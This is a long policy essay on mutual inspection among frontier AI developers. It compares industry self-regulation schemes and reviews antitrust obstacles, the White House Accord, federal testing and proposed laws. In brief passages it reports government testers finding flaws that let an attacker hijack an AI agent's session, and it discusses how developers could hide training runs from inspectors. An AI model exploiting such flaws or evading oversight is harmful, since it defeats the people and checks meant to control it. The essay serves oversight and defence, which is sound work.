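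By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required third-party verification of a security program. It later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. But the data in his study with Lenox end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification helped here. Certification also mainly shows that a company has management procedures, and a company with procedures may still pollute. The White House Accord, with its voluntary pledges and auditors hired by the companies, looks more like this later version of Responsible Care than like INPO.

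### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis wants to copy for AI, has much more control over its members. In 1938, Congress let associations of brokers regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest of these associations merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

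With few exceptions, a brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join FINRA, so unlike a chemical maker, it can't avoid the rules by staying out. FINRA's own employees inspect the firms, and competitors don't see each other's books. The inspectors can demand records and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, examines its work and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

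FINRA's power comes mainly from its ability to expel members. In 2021 it fined the brokerage Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time. To deter the AI developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain $10 billion by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be about 175 times as large. Losing the right to do business would deter cheating far more than a fine like Robinhood's, but a private body can impose that penalty only if the law requires companies to be members to do business.

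Even so, many brokers with bad records keep working. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, about a third of them repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study shows that publishing someone's record doesn't stop other companies from hiring them, but it can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA.

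FINRA's most embarrassing case is Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, which collapsed in 2008. His firm was a member, and he had once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA had authority over his brokerage business but not over the investment-advice business where the fraud took place. The SEC did, but it also missed the fraud despite repeated tip-offs. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would likewise put it in a part of the company that inspectors couldn't enter.

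The SEC also tried a voluntary program, which from 2004 let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. The Deepwater Horizon commission used this case to argue that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

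### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but examiners have far more power. Federal agencies keep teams of examiners inside the largest American banks all year. These examiners can see almost any record, and their agencies can order a bank to fix a problem, restrict its business, fine it or remove its managers. The examiners' ratings and most of their findings are confidential.

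There is fairly good evidence that close supervision works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) relies on the fact that the Federal Reserve pays extra attention to the largest banks in each of its 12 districts. A bank can therefore receive more supervision than an equally large bank elsewhere, simply because its neighbors are smaller. The closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

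However, examiners can grow too close to the people they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His confidential 2009 report described a staff that deferred to the banks and was reluctant to speak up. One interviewee had noticed colleagues being won over within three weeks of starting the job. Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised, but it doesn't prevent them from becoming friendly with bank staff while they are examiners.

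A large inspection team can also fail to act on evidence it already has. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its London office, although one agency alone had about 65 examiners at the bank, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had withheld information, but also that the examiners had failed to follow up on reports showing that the traders were breaking the bank's own risk limits.

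Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the clearest example of slow escalation. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published the next month, the bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors didn't appreciate how vulnerable it had become. In November 2021, 16 months before it failed, they did find serious weaknesses in how it managed its cash. By the end it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Federal Reserve staff had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure, to make the bank fix some of them, and it still wasn't ready when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

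The review partly blamed a policy shift that had led supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. This caution is reasonable when a wrong accusation could start a run on a bank, and AI inspectors would be similarly cautious about accusing a developer. Such caution is a strong reason to fix deadlines in advance, as in the 28-day timetable for arbitration, so that nobody has to decide during a dispute whether the evidence is good enough to move to the next step.

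### How AI compares

The judgments about reputation, secrecy and the gain from cheating in this table are rough.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers | Stockbrokers | Large banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 22 INPO members | About 180 members, over 1,000 outside | Thousands | Dozens | A handful in the US, plus foreign rivals |
| One firm's accident hurts the rest | Severely | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, in a panic | Probably, if it is serious |
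| Pace of technical change | Slow | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Very fast |
| Secrets rivals could use | Few | Many | Some | Some | Many, and very valuable |
| Gain from cheating | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Large | Possibly enormous |

The most encouraging comparison is the number of firms. There are few enough AI developers that their chief executives could meet in one room and see each other's grades, as INPO's members do. Paying for inspectors shouldn't be a problem either. INPO has about 375 people, including those on loan, and an annual budget of about $110 million, which would be about $18 million for each of the six companies that signed the Accord. INPO keeps its experts by matching the industry's pay, so an AI inspectorate might have to spend more on salaries, but these companies could easily afford it.

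A shared reputation is a less dependable motive for peer inspection in AI than in nuclear power. After an accident at one AI company, voters might demand rules for all of them, as they did after Three Mile Island. But most utility customers couldn't switch to another utility, whereas OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic in minutes. A developer might therefore profit from a rival's accident, provided it wasn't too serious. The nuclear and chemical inspection schemes also began only after a disaster, and the accidents that worry AI researchers most might leave no chance to set one up afterwards.

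The comparison with nuclear power fails almost completely on the pace of technical change. INPO's inspectors can use what they learned at one reactor for years, because the next reactor works in much the same way. AI inspectors would have to keep relearning what a suspicious training run looks like. A visit every two years would also be useless when American developers are only months ahead of one another. INPO's newer methods are more relevant. Since 2014 its staff have continuously analyzed data from every plant, and they now send each American plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. AI inspectors would need their data more often than that, but developers' computers already record most of it.

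Secrecy is a serious obstacle, though the nuclear industry may soon provide a better test of it. Utilities have traditionally had little to hide from each other, and they lend INPO their engineers without much worry. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* argued that INPO's model would fit oil drilling less well, partly because oil companies have proprietary information to protect and executives who act together raise antitrust concerns. Both objections apply to AI. But INPO is now trying to recruit companies that are designing new kinds of reactor. These companies compete with each other and guard their designs. Place told Gallier that INPO was preparing nondisclosure agreements with some of them just to be able to talk. At least one of the companies has joined, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

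Developers should also keep the inspectors separate from their lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies while campaigning against regulation on their behalf. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had fallen to a level almost any company could meet. INPO avoids lobbying for nuclear power to protect its credibility.

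AI differs from these industries most in how much a company could gain by cheating. A utility that skimps on maintenance saves a little money and risks losing a plant worth billions. A developer that cheats on a slowdown might expect to gain a lasting lead in the most valuable technology in the world, and no scheme described here has had to deter a company with that much to gain. Members of the most influential schemes also stand to lose something they can't do without. A utility that left INPO could lose its insurance, and a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI developer that left a private inspection agreement today would keep its chips, its customers and its right to train models.

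## What government sponsorship adds in the United States

The federal government could threaten a developer with penalties that no private agreement can impose, such as a ban on training large models. Each lesser level of involvement also makes something possible that companies can't easily arrange for themselves.

| Level of involvement | What it makes possible | Position in early December 2026 |
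|---|---|---|
| Convening | Rivals meet and commit to the same text | The White House Accord and a task force |
| Legal protection | Rivals agree on a limit without fear of an antitrust suit | None so far |
| Technical support | Inspectors draw on the government's experts and secret knowledge | Voluntary testing of models |
| Powers of access | Inspectors see records that a company would rather not show | No federal power designed for AI developers |
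| Penalties | A cheat loses more than a contract could take | No federal penalties for racing |

The government has begun with convening, the easiest level. Legal protection matters more for a slowdown, because two American companies might break the law by signing the kind of agreement described earlier.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. A company that joins such an agreement can't defend itself by showing that it meant well.

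A cap on training looks a lot like a limit on output, since customers would get better models later than under competition. Enforcers have treated slower technical progress as a competition problem before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to avoid cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would have a more sympathetic case, because the carmakers were accused of holding back technology that protects the public, but this difference may not help them much.

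The developers mainly argue that competition is making AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that engineers who competed on price would do shoddy and unsafe work. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits.

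Safety standards are easier to defend than limits on pace. If developers agree to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, they can still compete to pass the test sooner or do better than it requires. Customers also learn something about the product that they couldn't check for themselves. Courts therefore usually apply the rule of reason to standards, although rivals can abuse the standard-setting process. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of them in 1988.

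No court has ruled on an agreement between AI developers, so the judgments in this table are rough.

| What the rivals agree to do | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the same evaluators and run the same safety tests | Low | Each stays free to develop as fast as it likes |
| Let a neutral inspectorate check records and report only a pass or a fail | Fairly low by itself | Rivals learn little about each other's plans |
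| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | High | They agree to delay improvements |
| Keep training below a cap | Highest | They limit how much each invests in a better product |

Inspection can also make a cap look worse in court. Members of a price-fixing cartel need to detect and punish anyone who secretly sells more than agreed, and a plaintiff could say that inspectors, sealed records and a forfeited bond serve the same purpose. Companies might not keep to the cap without these measures, so they can't simply leave them out to reduce their legal risk.

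### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four consumers brought a case of this kind, *Buist v. Anthropic*, six days after Amodei's September essay. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that includes xAI, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other subscribers across the country.

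The complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Stan reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk, and that the decision not to wait for one proves intent.

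The plaintiffs' claim that the developers agreed to slow down looks weak on the public evidence. Musk's "Dario is right" doesn't commit xAI to anything, and Altman's one clear promise was to let evaluators in. But the several weeks of joint work may have produced emails and drafts, which the plaintiffs could obtain if a judge lets the case proceed. If the developers signed a cap on training, future plaintiffs would have a written agreement to cite, instead of having to piece one together from posts and interviews as the current plaintiffs do.

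Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers. Suppose 30 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a jury decides that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. The damages would be $360 million for each year of the slowdown, or $1.08 billion after tripling. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount and would have no right to make the others contribute. A small developer might reasonably refuse to sign any agreement that carried this risk.

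The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which rivals have long been free to do together. Developers can therefore safely campaign for a law that slows all of them, even if they can't safely agree to slow down in the meantime.

### Four ways to get legal protection

The companies have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room to cooperate on safety than this debate suggests, and he points to existing routes that offer different degrees of protection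 and oversight. Three existing procedures are worth comparing with a new statute.

The simplest option is a *business review letter*. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000 it cleared a plan by the electric power industry's research institute to share information about cyberattacks, which is a fairly close precedent for safety talks between AI developers. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within a week. But it can change its mind later, and the letter doesn't bind anyone else, so it couldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

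The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* protects joint research. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing an agreement owe only actual damages if they lose a private suit. In the example above, that would be $360 million instead of $1.08 billion. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason. The act would suit two developers that wanted to build better compute accounting tools together. It probably wouldn't cover a training cap, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture.

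Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives much stronger protection. If the President finds a direct threat to national defense, the government can bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Companies that follow the agreement's terms have a defense against both government and private antitrust suits.

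The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical goods. AI developers would use it to hold back production, and a court might doubt that Congress intended this. The companies would have a better argument if the agreement dealt with a specific danger, such as models that can attack military networks, than if it slowed all development. They would also need the President to agree that there was a threat.

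A *new statute* could remove the doubt. A narrow one might protect only agreements that the companies file with a regulator and publish, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after two years. Congress could also impose the cap itself. Developers would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with their rivals, so they wouldn't need an exemption.

| Route | Protection from private suits | Could it cover a training cap? | Main condition |
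|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | None | Yes, but only against a suit by the Justice Department | The department approves the plan in advance |
| Cooperative research act | Actual damages instead of triple | Probably not | Companies notify both agencies |
| Section 708 | A full defense if they follow the agreement | Possibly | The President and Attorney General make formal findings |
| New statute | Whatever Congress provides | Yes | Congress passes it |

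Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it once it is outdated, whereas Congress might write bad rules into law. Guidance is sensible for safety standards, but guidance that still allows private suits may not be enough to get a cautious company to sign a cap on training.

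The administration has become less receptive, at least in public. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Later that month, a senior American official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging".

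### What the Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the government's main attempt at convening so far. Its name comes from the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence. It consists of a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

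1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

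The first commitment is better than a promise to test finished models because it covers training. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators. That comparison seems generous, since a company can hire an auditor without giving the auditor the access an employee has.

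Microsoft and Amazon, which both run large cloud businesses, didn't sign. Inspectors would need a cloud company's records to check what a developer did on rented chips. Nvidia did sign, but the four commitments don't require it to disclose who bought its chips, the information that would most help inspectors find undeclared clusters.

Within about a week of the Accord, Trump announced a task force to follow it up (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson is a vice chair. In December the task force and the six companies agreed on the Accord's first dates.

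Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to have its own staff monitoring model safety, an outside auditor under contract, and a public plan with dates for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and independent board members should have met to review whether it is complying.

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. The board review has the same deadline as the standards, so a committee that meets on time may have little to review. Companies only have to "aim" to hold that meeting. The dates don't establish how much access the auditors get, who else reads their reports, or what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

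They are still an improvement on the September text, which had no dates. By February, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether the board committee has met. A company that can't answer would be embarrassed in front of the President as well as its competitors, and that may be enough to make the companies set up the basic structures.

The Accord doesn't create mutual inspection, because the companies have made parallel promises to the government but none to each other. Suppose Google's auditor finds that the company's monitoring failed during a training run. Google's board committee receives the report, but Anthropic has no right to see it or to respond by relaxing its own controls. The task force could ask Google for an explanation, but the Accord gives it no power to demand one.

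The task force could bring the arrangement closer to mutual inspection without a new law. It could ask the six companies to give their auditors the same instructions and access, and to let the auditors exchange short statements on whether each company had followed its safety procedures. This would not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so the antitrust risk should be modest.

The President's approval does not necessarily protect the companies' meetings from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about gasoline prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The signatories would be wise to ask for a business review letter before agreeing on anything beyond safety standards. At least Ferguson, one of the people they have to persuade, already sits on the task force.

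### Federal testing and powers of access

The government's technical support comes mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find problems that a developer's own staff have missed. But CAISI was testing a product with the company's cooperation, which is a different task from finding a training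 run that a company wants to hide.

An executive order in June 2026 added a voluntary pre-release review of models the government designates as covered frontier models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). A pre-release review can't establish how a company developed a model or what else the company is training.

CAISI could do more for mutual inspection by helping to build it. It could test methods of compute accounting in government data centers, publish a standard format for declarations, and train inspectors who work for other organizations. Companies could use all of these without giving the government any of their secrets. This work would also help with the shortage of research that Baker and colleagues found.

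The government has already required something like a declaration. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, the results of certain safety tests, and very large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A company that filed a false report with the government could face legal penalties, whereas giving a false account to a private inspector may only be a breach of contract.

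Legal powers of access would be most useful against companies that never agreed to an inspection. With a suitable law, the government could demand sales records from chip makers, usage records from cloud companies, and entry to a data center that a developer had left out of its declaration. Inspectors would normally need a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision on workplace safety, a judge can issue one as part of a neutral inspection program, without evidence that the company has broken a rule. That suits routine inspections, because nobody has to accuse a competitor first.

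Congress could also protect employees who talk to inspectors. Two developers can agree not to punish such employees, but an engineer who is fired may not be able to enforce a contract between two companies. A statute could let the engineer sue directly. OpenAI's dispute with its three safety researchers gives employees reason to want this legal protection.

AI Futures Project thinks the government could today require American companies to pace frontier development, with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". That is plausible for a crude measure such as a cap on very large training runs, since only a few companies can carry them out. It is much less plausible for a limit on AI-run research, which even inspectors with full access would struggle to check.

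### Proposals for binding law

The most detailed proposal from a developer's chief executive is in Amodei's second essay, which offers five principles for federal legislation:

1. *Risk assessment.* Developers assess the risks of their models. Amodei notes that some requirements of this kind already exist, and links to a California law.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Outsiders check the models and the company's safety work.
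3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer admits outsiders with access like an employee's.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* Developers wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The law blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles would give inspectors something to examine and the right to examine it. The other two would set the limits that rivals can't safely agree on under current antitrust law. Together, the five would achieve much of what a mutual arrangement would. A developer would no longer need a second signatory, because the law would bind every American rival on the same day. But it would have to trust the government to enforce the rules, and it could no longer withdraw if a rival cheated.

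Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz goes further and would leave states free to regulate frontier AI, while accepting more federal control over matters such as deepfakes and child safety. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes almost the reverse, with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control reserved for the federal government and most other subjects left to the states. States would keep full authority until Congress enacts a strong framework.

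ARI's division makes more sense for inspection. A developer's computing may be spread over several states, and an inspectorate would waste a lot of time if each state defined a training run differently. But a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws would be worse than several definitions, so the condition about a strong framework matters.

ARI also warns that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text, which is a fair criticism of the outline. A bill would have to define capabilities research precisely enough for an inspector to tell on day 10 whether a company had begun using its new model for that research. It would also have to name and fund an agency, and state what happens when a company's safety work is late.

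OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint proposes a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act takes a third approach, which involves licensed outside organizations. None of these proposals has become law.

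The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is at the far end of the range. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Under a ban, inspectors would check that companies had stopped certain work altogether, which is usually easier than checking how fast they were doing it.

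The prospects for these bills are uncertain. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes, so more bills may get a hearing. But Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

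A law would also need much larger penalties than those now in force. California's fines for frontier developers go up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $10 billion by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion if the developer lost that gain when caught, or $20 billion if it kept the gain. That is 10,000 to 20,000 times California's maximum. A regulator could more realistically deter cheating by suspending a company's right to do large training runs.

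### A standards body with legal backing

Hassabis's proposal for an American standards body falls between the Accord and direct regulation. The industry would supply the expertise and much of the money, and the body would test frontier models before release. He would pattern it on FINRA, which brokers must join. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up a body through their current talks and Congress did nothing, a company that disliked its rules could leave.

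Such a body would have some legal protection from the start. A 2004 amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages a standards organization can face and requires courts to judge its conduct under the rule of reason. To qualify, the organization has to be open to interested parties, balance their interests and allow appeals. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part, so they could still face triple damages if they used the body to hide an agreement on the pace of development.

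The body could also start with a narrow job and take on more. It might begin by setting common tests, then license the auditors that the Accord companies hire, and later run site inspections if Congress gave it the power. Developers would get used to dealing with the same inspectors before anyone asked them to accept a limit. The risk is that developers would control the body by then and keep it from going beyond tests.

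Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, suggests a different division of labor. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes registering frontier models and creating what she calls regulatory markets. The government would set the goals and license private regulators, and each company would have to choose one. Competition should encourage the regulators to develop better methods, but they could also compete by being lenient, so the government would have to check their work and withdraw licenses when necessary. For mutual inspection, it would be simpler to require all frontier developers to use the same regulator, or at least the same tests.

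### Whether incumbents would write the rules for themselves

Ferguson suspects that established companies want regulations to keep newcomers out and an exemption that lets them stop competing with each other. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself either, and he objects to letting the leading company decide what the rules should be. But he isn't against rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and describes the present race between unencumbered companies as a recipe for the worst outcomes.

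Whether a rule protects incumbents depends a good deal on its design. Audits and licenses cost roughly the same for large and small companies, so they tend to favor large ones. A cap on training compute has the opposite effect at first, because it restricts only companies big enough to reach it and lets others catch up. After that, the cap makes it harder for them to overtake the leaders.

The private agreement's lead-based release clause, which lets the two leaders speed up together when a third company gets close, is much harder to defend. The leaders may have good reasons for wanting it, such as keeping a careless developer out of first place, but a judge would see two dominant companies coordinating their response to a challenger. A government that approved the agreement should insist on removing the clause or deciding for itself when the limit ends.

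Three other measures would also make capture harder: publishing the terms, letting smaller developers, customers and independent researchers comment before the agreement takes effect, and having it expire unless officials find that it is still needed. These measures do not guarantee good rules, but the government has to deal with incumbents in any case, because nobody else has frontier training runs to inspect.

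### Whether politicians would direct the inspectors

A government could use inspections to reward companies it likes and punish those it doesn't. This is a real risk for Anthropic. Basu describes its chief executive as a "MAGA bogeyman". An official who wanted to hurt the company could order repeated inspections, leak an unproven finding or delay a certificate until Anthropic changed its position on an unrelated issue.

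Antitrust enforcement has raised similar suspicions before. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then closed it the next year without taking action. A department lawyer later told Congress that the department's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. An internal review, however, found the decision reasonable. AI companies that relied on a business review letter could face the same uncertainty if they displeased the White House.

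Independent agencies used to offer some protection. But a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Congress would probably have trouble shielding the head of a new AI agency from dismissal. This is a good argument for a private inspectorate that the government supervises but doesn't run. The law could give inspectors fixed terms, fund them through fees on developers, and let a company ask a court to stop an inspection that went beyond the published rules.

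### Whether a government that wants speed can sponsor a slowdown

Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on the day of the Accord he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. On the same occasion, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An administration with these priorities might help inspectors look for stolen model weights or dangerous capabilities but refuse to let them enforce a limit on the pace of AI development.

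That would still be worth having, because inspectors who learned to check safety procedures and count chips under one administration could enforce a cap under the next. A government that opposes a slowdown could also let companies try one by issuing a letter saying it did not intend to sue over a specific, published agreement. It wouldn't have to endorse the agreement or spend money on it.

However, weak sponsorship can take the place of something stronger. A company that has signed the Accord and hired an auditor can tell the public it has done what the President asked, much as OpenAI did with its embedded assessments. Developers that want mutual inspection should therefore treat the Accord's commitments as a minimum and make additional promises to each other where the law allows.

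### What smaller companies would have to pay

An inspectorate as expensive as the nuclear industry's would cost each of six companies about $18 million a year. That is 0.09% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 9% for one that takes in $200 million. The smaller company would also have fewer engineers to spare from their normal work to answer inspectors' questions.

Legislators can reduce the burden by charging companies according to their computing power and exempting those below a threshold. California reserves its most demanding rules for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A rule like that would not apply to a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model for hospitals.

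A threshold could also miss dangerous models, because as algorithms improve, a small company may be able to build one with less computing power than the law covers. Companies just below the threshold have a reason to stay there. Registration of the kind Hadfield proposes could help if it applied at a lower threshold than inspection. A small developer would fill in a form describing its most capable model and its computing power, and inspectors would visit only if the answers suggested it was approaching the frontier.

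## When the other party is in another country

American law doesn't apply to a training run in Hangzhou, where the Chinese developer DeepSeek is based. If American developers slow down together, by contract or because Congress requires it, they will still worry about Chinese developers. Asking DeepSeek to sign the same contract wouldn't help much.

American and Chinese laws both make inspection difficult. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as exporting it to China. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and a broad espionage law makes it risky to gather business information there. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five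 Chinese employees. An OpenAI engineer who asked to read DeepSeek's training code would probably be taking a bigger risk than those employees did.

A private inspection also wouldn't be credible. The Chinese government could order DeepSeek to leave a project out of its declaration, or run the project itself, and OpenAI couldn't penalize either of them. DeepSeek would have similar doubts about OpenAI, which has contracts with the US military.

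The American and Chinese governments have solved a smaller problem of this kind. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade China kept the board's inspectors out, and the audit firms couldn't settle the matter themselves because Chinese law barred them from handing over their audit papers. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges. The two countries' regulators reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks examining audit files in Hong Kong. Audit papers are much less sensitive than training code, but the case shows that China will admit foreign inspectors when its government has a strong enough reason.

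### States as guarantors

In an agreement between states, each government would vouch for its own developers, admit the other's inspectors and answer for any breach. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for what their private companies do in space. A similar clause for AI would prevent the US or Chinese government from dismissing a forbidden training run as a private company's mistake.

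A domestic inspection scheme could give the United States most of what it would need for its side of such an agreement. By the time talks began, it would have a working definition of a training run, trained inspectors, and declarations that had already been checked. It could then offer to let Chinese inspectors recheck a sample of this work as soon as China allowed the same in return. Without domestic inspections, American negotiators would be promising a limit when their government couldn't confirm that American companies were keeping to it.

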